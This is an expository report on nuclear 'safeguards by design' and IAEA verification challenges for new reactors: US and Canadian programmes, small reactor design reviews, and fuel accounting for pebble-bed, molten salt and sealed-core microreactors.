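The United States developed its own version of safeguards by design around the time of the Vienna workshop. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, made it central to its Next Generation Safeguards Initiative. The Initiative aimed to help the IAEA and other countries develop the idea and to make it normal practice in new American facilities.

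The Initiative used the broader definition of safeguards by design, which includes safety and security, partly because American regulators also use "safeguards" for the measures a plant's owner takes against theft. *Safeguards and Security by Design for A/SMRs at Argonne* (Gariazzo, 2026) compares the two meanings. The owner is responsible for domestic safeguards, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees, while the IAEA is responsible for international safeguards. Only nuclear material accounting appears in both.

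Bjornard and colleagues also give practical reasons for the broader definition. Owners of American nuclear facilities had to make expensive security upgrades after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the authors wanted future plants to rely less on guards. They also argue that safety analysis can reduce false alarms in international safeguards. Accidents and equipment failures cause most false alarms, and safety engineers already list such events and estimate how often they will occur. Safeguards designers can use that list to identify events that would interrupt their cameras or disturb their measurements.

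Missed diversions are different because they result from a state's decision, not chance. Bjornard and colleagues think safeguards could deter a state even if it had a 10% chance of escaping detection, since no rational government would accept a 90% chance of getting caught. This is plausible for a reactor, where inspectors count fuel assemblies, but much less reassuring for a large bulk plant. With a 1% measurement uncertainty and a 5% false alarm rate, Rokkasho's annual material balance alone would miss a loss of 8 kg of plutonium about 94% of the time.

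The Initiative's researchers used their definition to propose a 55-step design process. At each design phase, a safeguards and security team would define the requirements and the threats, identify what an adversary might target, rank the plant's vulnerabilities and change the design to reduce them. The team would then test the result against agreed criteria and repeat these steps if it fell short. Each phase would produce a report on the effectiveness of safeguards, similar to the safety reports that nuclear projects already produce. The owner would have to approve the design and its remaining risks before the project could move on.

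This process gives a project manager the deadlines and documents that the IAEA's guide lacks. But 41 of its 55 steps deal with the Department of Energy's domestic requirements, and only 14 with the IAEA's. An exporter would have to rework most of the process for a customer with a different regulator. Bjornard and colleagues recognised this and suggested looking for a minimum set of requirements that many states share. In 2009 the main products were a framework, flowcharts and a list of requirements for the process, which the researchers considered ready for a pilot test on a real project.

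The Department of Energy now focuses on helping individual reactor developers. Gariazzo, who leads a non-proliferation group at Argonne National Laboratory, describes several programmes that fund this work. Advanced Reactor International Safeguards Engagement (ARISE) covers IAEA safeguards, and International Nuclear Security for Advanced Reactors (INSTAR) covers protection against theft and sabotage. A third, Advanced Reactor Safeguards and Security, supports research on domestic requirements.

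In the INSTAR project, Argonne researchers are using a large test rig to study whether an attacker could disable a cooling system that works without pumps. Designers often present such systems as a safety advantage, so a weakness would matter for both safety and security. In the ARISE project, Argonne and Los Alamos National Laboratory are looking for gaps in how the IAEA would end safeguards when new types of reactor close. The department also runs a joint workshop on safeguards and security by design, so the broad American definition is still in use, even though separate offices fund the two subjects.

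### Canada's reactors and the limits of foresight

Canada had started much earlier, with its CANDU reactors, which inspectors found hard to monitor. These reactors use heavy water and take on new fuel while running, so the IAEA cannot keep the core sealed the way it does at most light water reactors. Inspectors also have no physical access to the fuel before it reaches the storage pool.

From 1978 Canada paid for research with the IAEA on instruments that could track fuel automatically. Core discharge monitors detect irradiated fuel as it leaves the reactor, and bundle counters record the bundles on their way to the pool. These instruments became part of the standard CANDU design, and Whitlock and colleagues cite them as an early success for safeguards by design.

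The same reactors now need expensive new equipment. Kanasewich, who directs the international safeguards division of Canada's nuclear regulator, describes a project to monitor spent fuel as operators load it into dry storage and move it (*Canada's Experience with Safeguards-By-Design (SBD) for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)*). Inspectors currently check these transfers in person, making about 30 unannounced inspections a year, but the IAEA wants to rely more on cameras and unattended instruments at the country's 19 reactors.

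Installing them should take five years and cost several million dollars. Canada's reactors entered service over about two decades, and their designs changed in that time, so each site needs different equipment. The IAEA, the regulator and the operators have to agree on what to install, make sure it does not interfere with safety, and negotiate who pays.

Kanasewich presents this as evidence for designing safeguards in from the start. It is fair evidence that retrofitting takes a lot of time and negotiation. The evidence on cost is weaker, because several million dollars is a modest sum for a fleet of 19 power reactors, and nobody has estimated what the same equipment would have cost at the design stage.

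The original designers probably couldn't have avoided the problem either. The IAEA's plan for more remote monitoring grew out of a change in its general approach to Canada after 2005, when it first concluded that all of the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Nobody designing a reactor in the 1970s could have predicted that, but they could have provided spare space, power and cable routes.

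Small reactors might vary less from site to site, because vendors hope to build many copies of one design. If the first copy accommodates safeguards well, the others will too. A later upgrade would also cost about the same at every site. Kanasewich is cautious, because a regulator may demand changes and a site with little water or a high earthquake risk may need a different layout. Standardisation would also repeat any mistake in the design, a drawback Kanasewich does not discuss. If a vendor leaves out a cable passage, every copy will lack it.

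### Talking to the designers of small reactors

Almost a hundred small reactor designs were in development when Whitlock and colleagues wrote. The IAEA could not simply approach the companies directly, because it works for its member states and contacting one private company in a crowded market might look like favouring it over its competitors.

In 2018 the IAEA found a way around this through its Member State Support Programmes, under which governments pay for safeguards research and development. A government and a reactor designer volunteer together, and the designer explains to IAEA staff how the reactor works, what fuel it uses and how the fuel moves. The two sides look for problems, which may lead to a change in the design or to research on a new instrument. They write up the results together in a safeguards technical report. When a state later declares that it will build the reactor,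 IAEA staff can use the report as a starting point.

Nine countries, including Russia, China and the United States, had joined the task when Whitlock and colleagues described it, and a tenth has joined since. The reactors range from floating power stations to very small units for remote sites. The American support programme cannot nominate individual companies, again for fear of favouritism, so it brings the IAEA together with the industry as a whole. Some designers have then approached the agency themselves.

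Progress has been slower than the IAEA expected. Designers have more urgent work, and some worry about confidentiality and cost. The agency also has limited staff and may have to give priority to mature designs or deal with similar reactors as a group. A company that cooperates gets advice, but a technical report does not bind the IAEA, which decides on the actual safeguards later in consultation with the host state and the operator.

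World Nuclear News' *South Korea to submit safeguards report for SMR design* describes the country's technical report on its SMART100 reactor as the first output of the 2018 task. The SMART100 is a pressurised water reactor, a type of light water reactor, that produces 110 megawatts of electricity. The IAEA was to review whether it could safeguard the reactor efficiently, including how inspectors would get access, check the design and account for the fuel.

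The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, which developed the reactor, says it considered safeguards from the beginning. But SMART100 received its standard design approval in 2024, before the institute announced the report. The discussions with the IAEA may well have influenced the design before then, but if the review finds something that needs to change, the institute will have to alter a design that the safety regulator has already approved.

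Canada and the IAEA developed new instruments for a reactor that ordinary methods could not cover, and operators have used them for decades. South Korea, by contrast, has documented how the IAEA might safeguard a small version of a reactor type that inspectors know well. That could save time for a future customer, but it is a much easier test of the method than a reactor with unfamiliar fuel. The technical reports are internal, so outsiders cannot see whether the talks changed a design.

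### Still voluntary in 2026

In May 2026 Gariazzo described safeguards by design as "completely voluntary, driven by the designer", but national regulators are starting to ask about it. Jae Sung Lee, who leads the IAEA's small-reactor task, told World Nuclear News that many countries were including it in their licensing of small reactors, though he did not name them.

Canada's regulator offers vendors an optional three-phase design review before they apply for a licence, and safeguards come up in every phase. In Britain, draft regulations from the UK Government (2026) would require operators who decide to change the purpose or capacity of a nuclear facility to give the regulator preliminary design information as soon as they make that decision, and the final design at least 200 days before the change begins. Operators would remain free to choose the design. Neither the Canadian review nor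 the British draft makes safeguards by design a condition for a licence or an export.

A host state or an operator can go further than these governments have by including safeguards in its specification when it buys a plant, as Whitlock and colleagues suggest. The designer would then have a contractual reason to provide the cable passages and camera positions, and the price would include their cost. This only works if the customer knows enough to ask, and a country buying its first reactor may not.

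A legal requirement for safeguards by design would reach every vendor, including those whose customers do not ask for it. It would probably be effective, since Whitlock and colleagues find that companies often hesitate to do what their regulator has not prescribed or encouraged. Deciding what the law should demand is difficult, because a regulator cannot check a design against an IAEA safeguards approach that has not been finalised. The regulator could more easily require a vendor to consult the IAEA before the design is final, or to provide basic infrastructure such as backup power and spare cable routes.

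The IAEA continued to rely on persuasion at its safeguards symposium in Vienna in November 2026, the first since 2022. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, announced that safeguards by design would be a central focus, with an evening for companies to show their technology and a training day for engineers, designers and project managers. At the opening, Massimo Aparo, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, said that working more closely with industry and regulators on design was one of the main advances of the previous four years, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency has its own reasons to want plants that are easier to inspect. It maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, and Aparo said before the symposium that its finances were under more strain than ever.

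## Pebble-bed and molten salt reactors: fuel that cannot be counted

At a light water reactor, inspectors count a few hundred numbered fuel assemblies, which sit under a closed lid for a year or more at a time. A pebble-bed reactor's fuel is hundreds of thousands of identical balls that move through the core while the reactor runs. In a liquid-fuelled molten salt reactor, the uranium is dissolved in hot salt that circulates through the core, so there are no pieces to count.

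(A few designs, including Kairos Power's in the United States, use molten salt only as the coolant and have pebbles as fuel. For an inspector these are pebble-bed reactors.)

### One ball's route through the core

China's HTR-PM, a demonstration plant in Shandong province, has two pebble-bed reactors that drive a single turbine. Each core is 3 metres across and 11 metres high (Li, 2025, *Spent fuel management in HTR-PM*). The fuel balls are about 6 cm wide, and loosely piled balls fill roughly 61% of the space, so each core has room for about 420,000.

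Each ball contains about 7 g of uranium in 200 g of graphite and has no serial number. The uranium is in tiny TRISO particles, whose ceramic coatings hold in the radioactive products of fission even at very high temperatures.

A fuel pebble arrives in a drum sealed at the fuel factory. Gas pressure and gravity move it through pipes to the top of the core, and it then sinks slowly through the pile. Nobody can predict its path, and a pebble near the edge receives different radiation from one in the middle. At the bottom, an instrument estimates the pebble's burnup, the energy it has produced per tonne of fuel. Pebbles with useful life left go back to the top, and spent ones go to a storage canister.

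Each HTR-PM reactor discards about 400 balls a day, so the average ball stays in the core for nearly three years. *Burnup Monitoring for Pebble Bed Reactor Systems* (McElroy, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates up to seven passes through the core per ball for the PBMR-400, a South African design. If the HTR-PM's balls made six passes each, one would leave the core every 36 seconds, including those that are then returned to it.

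Canada's CANDU reactors also refuel while running, but their fuel bundles are much larger and fewer than pebbles, and each is numbered. Boyer, Beddingfield and colleagues concluded in *Pebble Bed Modular Reactor Safeguards* that the South African design fitted none of the IAEA's existing reactor categories, and suggested a new one, the "Bulk-Fuel Reactor".

### Eighty thousand balls

In *Nuclear Material Control & Accounting for Pebble Bed Reactors*, Kovacic, Gibbs and colleagues (2023) simulated the routes of individual balls through the PBMR-400 to find out how much plutonium a spent ball contains. The balls started with 9 g of uranium each and ended with an average of 0.124 g of plutonium. A state would need about 64,000 spent balls to obtain a significant quantity of plutonium, which is 8 kg.

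The HTR-PM's balls contain less uranium but reach about the same burnup. If the plutonium scales with the uranium, each spent ball has about 0.097 g:

| | PBMR-400 (simulated) | HTR-PM (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium in a fresh ball | 9 g | 7 g |
| Plutonium in a spent ball | 0.124 g | 0.097 g |
| Spent balls per significant quantity | 64,000 | 83,000 |
| Balls in a storage canister | 2,000 | 40,000 |
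| Canisters per significant quantity | 32 | 2 |

Both results fall within the range of 50,000 to 100,000 balls that Cipiti, Cheng and colleagues give in *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection White Papers*. It summarizes work for the Generation IV International Forum, through which governments cooperate on advanced reactors.

The 83,000 balls would weigh about 17 tonnes and make up 28% of what the plant's two reactors discharge in a year. At the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, by comparison, 8 kg is only about a thousandth of a year's plutonium at full capacity. A ball counter therefore doesn't have to be very accurate. If it missed 1% of the discharged balls, or about 2,900 a year, the missed balls would contain less than 0.3 kg of plutonium a year and would take 28 years to add up to a significant quantity.

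Fresh balls are no easier to use. The HTR-PM's fuel is 8.5% uranium-235, so a state would need about 126,000 fresh balls to collect the 75 kg of uranium-235 that counts as a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium.

These figures are for a state that takes ordinary fuel. A state could instead misuse the reactor by feeding in balls made to produce plutonium and removing them early. A counter would register them as normal, so inspectors also need to know what is inside the balls.

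### Drums, counters and canisters

Most proposals for pebble-bed reactors combine item accounting with bulk accounting. They treat the sealed drums of fresh fuel and the sealed canisters of spent fuel as items, and the loose pebbles in between as bulk material. Inspectors can compare the number of pebbles that went in with the number that came out, but they cannot identify individual pebbles.

Kovacic and colleagues suggest treating each drum or canister as a batch and recording the number of balls as pieces within it. The receiving plant would probably accept the factory's figures for fresh fuel, because remeasuring it would be expensive. Batches also avoid a rounding problem, since the plutonium in a single ball would round to zero in accounts kept in whole grams.

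The counts are only useful if no ball can bypass the counters, which depends on the building's layout. *Safeguards-system for pebble bed reactors* describes an early solution at Germany's 300-megawatt THTR, where the builders arranged the structure so that every ball had to pass one counter on its way into the core and another on its way out. Cipiti and colleagues expect that seals and cameras would have to cover the whole ball-handling system.

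Operators also load plain graphite balls, mainly during start-up, and these could replace fuel balls without changing a simple count. A radiation detector beside the counter could distinguish a spent fuel ball from one that never contained uranium. Breakage also complicates counting, because graphite is somewhat fragile and a broken ball may leave several pieces to account for.

Each HTR-PM canister holds 40,000 balls, so the plant needs fewer seals than it would with smaller canisters, but each canister contains nearly half a significant quantity. China chose dry storage, so inspectors cannot look for the blue glow that helps them recognise spent fuel under water. If a seal failed and the camera record had a gap, inspectors might have to verify tens of thousands of highly radioactive balls again. The canisters are to stay on site for the life of the plant, so inspectors would have to maintain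 continuity of knowledge for decades.

### Half a minute to read a ball

The burnup monitor measures gamma rays from caesium-137, which builds up steadily as fuel produces energy. At a light water reactor, technicians usually make such measurements years after the fuel has left the core, when most of the other radiation has died away. At a pebble-bed reactor, the monitor has to measure each pebble within days of its leaving the core, in less than a minute, and next to a running reactor.

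McElroy and colleagues, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, worked out that an unshielded detector one metre from a spent ball would receive more than 2 billion gamma rays a second, about 20,000 times what its electronics can handle. They had to move it back to 6 metres and let the gamma rays reach it only through a hole 4 mm wide. The area around the ball may be hotter than 100°C, while most commercial detectors need to stay below 50°C. Neutrons from the reactor also damage the detectors, and without enough shielding an operator might have to replace them several times a year.

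A designer who knows this can provide a straight sight line through the shielding and a cooled room at the far end. Adding these features to a finished plant would mean drilling through thick shielding beside the core.

The expected precision is about 2% in a 30-second measurement. This estimate comes from simulations and from measurements of real TRISO fuel, but much of that fuel had cooled for years and was far easier to measure. The Oak Ridge team also tried counting neutrons from irradiated samples in a shielded laboratory cell. They expected about 30 counts a second from a sample, but other fuel in the cell produced 2,200 a second, and they got no reliable data.

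Li reports that the HTR-PM measures every ball, which suggests that sorting balls by burnup works in practice. Accounting for plutonium is harder, because two balls with the same burnup may have taken different paths through the core and contain different amounts of plutonium. *Assessing a Comprehensive Material Control and Accounting Approach for Safeguarding Pebble-fueled Reactors* (Gariazzo and Chirayath, 2023) warns that estimating plutonium from burnup may therefore be imprecise.

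Differences between individual balls largely cancel out in a canister. Kovacic and colleagues calculate that 2,000 balls contain 248.4 g of plutonium, with a margin of 0.26 g. But an error in the reactor model would shift the plutonium estimate for every canister in the same direction, as a calibration error does at a bulk plant. Kovacic and colleagues recommend that operators dissolve and analyse a sample of spent balls in the early years to check the model.

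The operator needs the burnup monitor anyway, to avoid discarding good fuel or reusing bad fuel, and much of the equipment would therefore not be an extra cost of safeguards. Inspectors would still have to authenticate the monitor's data, a task that caused a lot of trouble with shared instruments at Rokkasho.

### Too late for the first plant, in time for the next?

The IAEA selected the HTR-PM for safeguards only in September 2017, when the design was complete and construction nearly so. Workers had poured the first concrete in December 2012, according to Zhang (2016). *Implementation of Safeguards Measures at the High Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Pebble-Bed Module*, a paper by Wang, Doo and colleagues, who include the plant's designers and IAEA staff, acknowledges that the late selection caused difficulties for both the operator and the agency. The paper draws on this experience to propose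 design changes for units that China might export.

That is a sensible use of a first plant, because in most customer countries, unlike in China, inspectors would have to cover every reactor. In August 2024 China's government approved a larger version, the HTR-PM600S, in which six reactors drive one turbine. If each reactor discards fuel balls at the same rate as today's, the plant will produce 2,400 spent balls a day.

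In the United States, Oak Ridge has advised Kairos Power and X-energy, which is developing a helium-cooled pebble-bed reactor called the Xe-100. The talks with X-energy covered burnup measurement, reactor modelling and how to declare the plutonium in spent fuel. The company's requirements for an accounting system were still unfinished in 2023. This work is meant to satisfy the American regulator, which is more concerned about theft than about diversion by the state, but the IAEA could also use much of the equipment.

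### Fuel that changes as it flows

The composition of a molten salt reactor's fuel changes constantly. Fission uses up uranium, some of the remaining uranium turns into plutonium, and radioactive products decay into other elements. The same happens in a light water reactor, but an inspector there can count the fuel assemblies without knowing exactly what is in them. In liquid fuel, a drop in uranium could mean that somebody has removed some or that the reactor has been running.

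The usual material balance therefore needs two extra terms:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions + calculated production − calculated consumption − removals − closing stock

Nobody can measure production and consumption directly, so they have to be calculated with a computer model of the reactor. Shoman and Higgins (2023), in *Material Accountancy for Molten Salt Reactors*, estimate that imperfect nuclear data alone cause an error in the calculated inventory of at least 4% in reactors that use slow neutrons and 0.25% in those that use fast ones.

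The closing stock is also hard to measure. Some fission products, including molybdenum and ruthenium, can come out of the salt and coat the vessel walls. The chemistry of many fuel salts is still uncertain, so uranium or plutonium might also settle in unexpected places. A sample of the flowing salt would miss any material stuck to a pipe, and draining the reactor would leave some of it behind.

Many designs also add fuel and remove waste while the reactor runs. Removing gases is fairly simple, but some designs also treat the salt chemically on site, which creates more streams to measure and puts separation equipment next to the fuel. Cipiti and colleagues expect these designs to need the strictest accounting. Reactors without such equipment would need new salt every four to eight years. If another plant processed the old salt, inspectors would face the usual problems of bulk accounting there.

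### A small error in a large stock

At Rokkasho the measurement error grows with the amount of plutonium that flows through the plant. In a molten salt reactor it grows with the amount inside, which can be more than a tonne. Shoman and Higgins, of Sandia National Laboratories in the US, simulated five published designs and calculated the uncertainty of the balance when each measurement has an error of 1%:

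| Design | Heat output | Material | Standard deviation of the balance | Loss detectable with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDR | 750 MW | Plutonium | 26 kg | 86 kg |
| MOSART | 2,400 MW | Plutonium | 141 kg | 463 kg |
| MSFR | 3,000 MW | Uranium-233 | 63 kg | 207 kg |
| REBUS | 3,700 MW | Plutonium | 242 kg | 794 kg |
| MCSFR | 6,000 MW | Plutonium | 88 kg | 289 kg |

(Uranium-233, which reactors make from thorium, can also serve in weapons. Its significant quantity is 8 kg, the same as for plutonium.)

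Even in the smallest reactor, the detectable loss is almost 11 significant quantities. In REBUS it is 99.

They also simulated removals of 8 kg of plutonium from the MSDR, with the stolen salt replaced by an equal mass of other salt to keep the level from falling. With a measurement error of 0.5%, the accounts had a 72% chance of revealing a quick removal in the first year. By the seventh year, after much more plutonium had built up, the chance was 8%, little more than the false alarm rate of about 5%, so inspectors would have learned almost nothing from the accounts. With an error of 0.1%, the chance in the seventh year was still 67%, but nobody can currently measure the salt in a running reactor that well.

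The real figures would probably be worse. The simulations left out deposits in pipes and most uncertainties about the salt's chemistry.

One simulated case shows how the choice of accounting boundaries can hide a theft. The MSFR has a second salt, the blanket, around its core. Thorium in the blanket turns first into protactinium-233 and then into uranium-233. In the simulation, someone removed 4 kg of protactinium, almost all that the blanket contained. Because the accounts treated both salts as one area, the much larger stock in the fuel salt masked the loss. Even with measurement errors of 0.1%, the chance of detection was no more than 14%.

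### Ways to follow the salt

Taking samples to a laboratory is the traditional method, and the equipment already exists. But Hoyt (2026), in *On line In line and At line Monitoring of MS Systems*, notes that it often needs a large and very radioactive sample, usually from one fixed point, and that the results arrive late. To get results sooner for chloride salts, Idaho National Laboratory is working on faster ways to dissolve samples and separate their uranium and plutonium (Snow, Squires and colleagues, 2025, *Rapid Analytical Methodology for Chloride Molten Salt Reactor Safeguards and Process Monitoring*). Instruments close to the process can give results almost at once, but Hoyt warns that one such arrangement also creates a possible diversion path, presumably because salt has to leave the main system to reach the instrument.

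Sensors inside the salt avoid that problem. Doniger, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Flow Enhanced Electrochemical Sensor Performance in Complex Salt Systems*, report five years of work on them at Argonne National Laboratory. An electrode applies a voltage that makes dissolved uranium lose electrons, and the resulting current shows how much uranium the salt contains. In still salt that was half uranium by weight, the average error was 0.8%, and adding nine elements as stand-ins for fission products did not disturb the readings. In flowing salt, repeated readings varied by about 1.3%. In another series of tests, the average error was 7.9%, which the researchers attribute mainly to poor data about the salt's density.

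These are good results for such a hostile environment, but they don't solve the accounting problem. If the sensor measured plutonium as well as it measures uranium, in a reactor that held 1,000 kg of plutonium, the constant error of 0.8% would come to 8 kg. Even if the random scatter cancelled out, the smallest detectable loss would be about 26 kg. Doniger and colleagues expect errors in a real reactor to be up to twice as large, and call the sensors' use for accounting "unclear".

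Computer models can estimate the whole inventory, including parts that no sensor reaches. But the models depend on the reactor's power history and on what the operator has added and removed, so an inspector who relied only on the operator's inputs would learn little about whether the operator was lying. Developers also take errors in the models seriously. At the American Nuclear Society's *Advances in Nuclear Nonproliferation Technology and Policy Conference* (2025), two employees of TerraPower, an American company developing a molten chloride reactor, presented a paper on how errors in burnup calculations affect the accounts.

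Measuring flows makes the large stock in the core matter less. Inspectors could check the fuel that enters and follow every transfer out of the reactor. Used salt would go into a tank watched by cameras. Once the tank was full, inspectors would measure its contents, seal it and count it as a single item. Material could still leave through an undeclared pipe, so inspectors would have to check the building carefully during construction.

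Process monitoring relies on indirect signs, as it does at Rokkasho. Pump speeds, temperatures and salt levels might all change if someone removed fuel. A diversion could also change the salt's composition. *Exploring diversion pathway analysis* (2025) simulated three ways of taking material from a fast molten salt reactor and found five isotopes whose amounts differed from normal. The differences remained after the diversion stopped, so an inspector might notice them months later.

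That result is encouraging but hard to reconcile with earlier work. According to Shoman and Higgins, previous studies found that changes in fission products could be difficult to detect even after large losses, and that uncertainty in the nuclear data could be greater than the changes. Whether these changes reveal a theft may depend on the reactor, the amount stolen and the quality of the measurements. All of this evidence comes from simulations.

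### Choices that would help inspectors

The simplest way to reduce uncertainty in the plutonium balance is to have less plutonium in the reactor. The MCSFR produces 60% more heat than REBUS, but its uncertainty is only about a third as large. Designers choose the fuel and core for many other reasons, so few would change them just to help inspectors, but they could compare the options while the core is still being designed.

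Accounting for the fuel and the blanket separately would make it harder to hide a loss from the smaller stock. Tanks of known shape for incoming and outgoing salt would be good places to measure it. Keeping chemical processing off site would remove the most difficult streams from the reactor, but may only move them elsewhere.

Shoman and Higgins think inspectors will probably have to rely heavily on containment and surveillance in the near term, with the reactor behind shielding and a seal or camera at every opening. This works best when there are few openings. Sensors need openings for their cables and replacement parts, so adding instruments to improve material accounting may make the enclosure harder to monitor.

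Developers have begun to test some of the equipment. Argonne's sensors ran for more than 900 hours in a loop of flowing salt at Kairos Power, and TerraPower tried a related type in a small vessel of still salt. Neither test involved radioactive material. The sensor at TerraPower measured chromium, a sign of corrosion, with a preliminary error of 9%. Both companies mainly wanted to monitor the condition of their equipment. Operators therefore have a reason to buy such sensors apart from safeguards, but the tests do not show that the sensors can keep track of plutonium.

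Hogue (2025), of Oak Ridge, points out that many instruments for measuring nuclear material in these reactors are still in early development and that there are few places to test them. Doniger and colleagues say they cannot fully assess their sensors until someone installs them in a working reactor. Some researchers are trying to identify gaps in measurement techniques before then. Batani (2026), in a thesis at the Polytechnic University of Milan, used expert judgements to assess how well existing techniques would suit a European design, the MSFR.

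### Is the fuel worth diverting?

Some designers argue that these fuels would be of little use to a state seeking weapons. Liu, Xia and colleagues, in *Safeguard challenges and consideration on nuclear safeguards for HTR-PM*, call pebble fuel unattractive for proliferation because the coated particles are hard to reprocess. Cipiti and colleagues add that nobody has a mature industrial method for reprocessing them, and that a state would need tonnes of pebbles for a weapon. Fuel salt is intensely radioactive, and the plutonium or uranium in it is often dilute.

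These are real obstacles, especially for thieves, who would have to move tonnes of dangerous material undetected. But someone who only wanted to spread radioactivity would need very little of it. Kovacic and colleagues compare a single spent ball to the most dangerous classes of industrial radiation source. Guards therefore have to protect every ball, while IAEA inspectors look for the loss of tens of thousands.

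The argument is weaker when the adversary is a state, which can build shielded cells and already controls the site and the trucks. Li, who works at the same Tsinghua University institute as Liu, told an IAEA meeting in 2025 that spent pebble fuel can be reprocessed, and showed methods for breaking down the pebbles chemically. Reprocessing may still be difficult, but that is a poor reason to leave the fuel unmonitored.

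Comprehensive safeguards agreements cover all nuclear material in peaceful use, including material that would be inconvenient for a weapon. Whitlock and colleagues list pebbles and molten salt among the new fuels that the IAEA must understand and be able to verify independently. They also warn that irradiated pebbles and solidified salt may be hard to check once in containers. The agency estimates that turning the plutonium in spent fuel into weapon components would take one to three months, and it has no longer estimate for coated particles or salt. A state that had never built a plant to process them would probably take longer, but inspectors can't assume that a state has no such plant.

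## Factory-fuelled microreactors: sealed cores and the vendor's costs

Inspectors could easily count the fuel in a factory-fuelled microreactor if they could see it. But workers load and close the core at the factory, and the whole reactor then goes by truck or ship to its owner, where nobody opens it. A "sealed core" is one that stays shut, and the seals that inspectors attach are separate devices. If the factory is in a state with nuclear weapons, the IAEA may have no right to check the fuel before the core is closed.

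Microreactors typically produce 1 to 20 megawatts of electricity. Developers want to sell them to remote towns, islands, mines and hospitals. Four American start-ups achieved their first chain reactions by a government deadline of 4 July 2026 but are still years from deployment, according to Luongo (2026), in *The Microreactor Miracle Meets a Morphing AI-Nuclear Future*.

### A power station in four containers

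Westinghouse, an American company, is developing a microreactor called eVinci. *Decarbonization of the Electric Power Sector and the Challenges Facing Advanced Reactors*, by Bredenkamp, Ezelarab and Grice, describes a plant that fits into four shipping containers and takes less than 30 days to install. It uses TRISO fuel particles, as a pebble-bed reactor does, but they are fixed in a graphite block. The uranium is high-assay low-enriched uranium, which contains between 5% and 20% uranium-235. Heat pipes, which are closed tubes of liquid metal, carry the heat out without pumps.

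Each core should run for at least eight years at full power. A new reactor then takes over beside the old one, which is taken away once it has cooled, so the site needs no store for spent fuel.

In 2022 Westinghouse and the Saskatchewan Research Council agreed to develop a project for an eVinci in Canada. If Westinghouse fuelled it in the United States, the reactor would travel from a nuclear-weapon state to one with a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

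A single microreactor core could contain 75 kg of uranium-235, which counts as a significant quantity. A hypothetical microreactor that produces 15 megawatts of heat for eight years generates 43,800 megawatt-days. Each megawatt-day requires the fission of about 1.05 grams of fuel, or 46 kg in total. Most of that is uranium-235, and the core needs a good deal more to sustain the chain reaction for the full eight years, so it could easily contain 75 kg when fresh.

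### Who can look inside, and when

The best time to verify the fuel is while workers are loading it. Inspectors could count the pieces, measure their enrichment, compare the reactor with its drawings and attach their own seals as soon as the core was closed.

Safeguards are voluntary in nuclear-weapon states, so inspectors could enter a factory in one only if that country's government offered it and the IAEA selected it. Britain, for example, offers civil facilities and the IAEA selects from them, according to *IAEA safeguards*, a page by the country's nuclear regulator, ONR. The agency did select China's HTR-PM pebble-bed plant, but only when construction was nearly complete.

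The country buying the reactor cannot give this permission, because its agreement does not provide access to a factory in another state. Whitlock and colleagues expect several states may have to negotiate access.

Without access to the factory, the IAEA cannot inspect the fuel until the reactor arrives. The host country's safeguards agreement then applies in full, but the fuel is behind shielding in a closed, helium-filled canister. The host must use the vendor's figures to declare material it has never seen, and must give the IAEA early design information that only the vendor has. Mayhew, in *Safeguards by Design and Advanced Reactors*, a 2024 conference paper, asks who would supply this information and under what arrangement, and finds no settled answer.

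The host may have little experience of such negotiations, since Westinghouse expects to sell to countries with no nuclear programme. *Applicability of the Milestones Approach to Deployments of Transportable Nuclear Power Plants* notes that a host state must still set up its own legal framework and a competent regulator.

### What a seal can carry abroad

An intact seal shows that nobody has opened the core since inspectors attached it. If they verified the fuel at the factory before sealing the core, they can accept that result in Canada. A seal first attached at the Canadian port cannot confirm what fuel was loaded at the factory.

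The seal also has to last much longer than one at an ordinary power station. *Analysis of safeguards verification challenges for long-life Small Modular Reactor cores*, a research proposal from Belgium's nuclear research centre, SCK CEN, points out that the IAEA developed its methods largely for reactors that refuel every year or two. If a seal fails at one of those reactors, inspectors can check the fuel at the next refuelling, but at an eVinci they might have to wait seven years.

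Measuring the fuel again after a seal fails is harder once the reactor has run. Before start-up the fuel is only weakly radioactive, so the reactor could go back to the factory for inspection if the government there agreed. After a few years of operation, opening the core requires heavy shielding and remote handling, which the owner will not have on site. Inspectors might then be unable to confirm the inventory until the reactor returned to the weapon state, and they would again need that state's permission to examine it.

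The IAEA therefore has good reason to want a second source of evidence from the start. Tsvetkov, Reyes and Sabharwall (2022), in *Maintaining End-to-End Safeguards Continuity-of-Knowledge*, propose optical fibres and other sensors to record radiation, temperature and vibration from the factory until the reactor's return, possibly with satellite tracking. They call the work exploratory.

Another idea is to image the core through the closed vessel using muons, particles produced by cosmic rays that can pass through metres of dense material. Uranium and other heavy elements deflect muons more than graphite does, so detectors on both sides of a reactor can be used to locate the uranium. Ughade and Chatzidakis (2026), in *Non-intrusive Monitoring of Sealed Microreactor Cores Using Physics-Informed Muon Scattering Tomography*, simulated this for a core modelled on eVinci, with 61 hexagonal fuel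 blocks. In the simulation, 3 million muons were enough to detect a single missing block. Realistic detector errors weakened the signal by only about 9%.

Muon scattering is promising, but nobody has shown that it works on a real core. Because scattering depends on density and chemical element, a dummy block of natural uranium would look the same as one of enriched uranium, even with better detectors. Inspectors would need another measurement, perhaps of radiation, to tell them apart.

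### A thousand sites

If a core held 150 kg of uranium-235, each of its 61 blocks would contain about 2.5 kg, and a state would need about 30 blocks to collect a significant quantity. It could take them all from one reactor or one each from 30 reactors, so inspectors have to consider the whole fleet.

Microreactor fleets could be large. Matching a large 1,000-megawatt power station would take 50 microreactors of 20 megawatts or 1,000 of 1 megawatt. The IAEA's high projection for 2060 includes 284,000 megawatts from small modular reactors of all kinds, or nearly 950 units of 300 megawatts, as Hunt (2026) reports in *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060*. If 1% of that capacity came from 5-megawatt microreactors, that would mean about 570 reactors.

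These sites would be awkward to inspect. Bredenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors could not easily reach a remote eVinci at short notice, that the few staff there would struggle to escort them, and that the containers have little room for IAEA sensors. Remote monitoring would help, but it needs a fast and secure data link, which such places may lack. The vendor will collect operating data from every unit anyway, and the IAEA could use some of it, but only if it could authenticate the readings. Arranging authentication afterwards proved expensive at Rokkasho.

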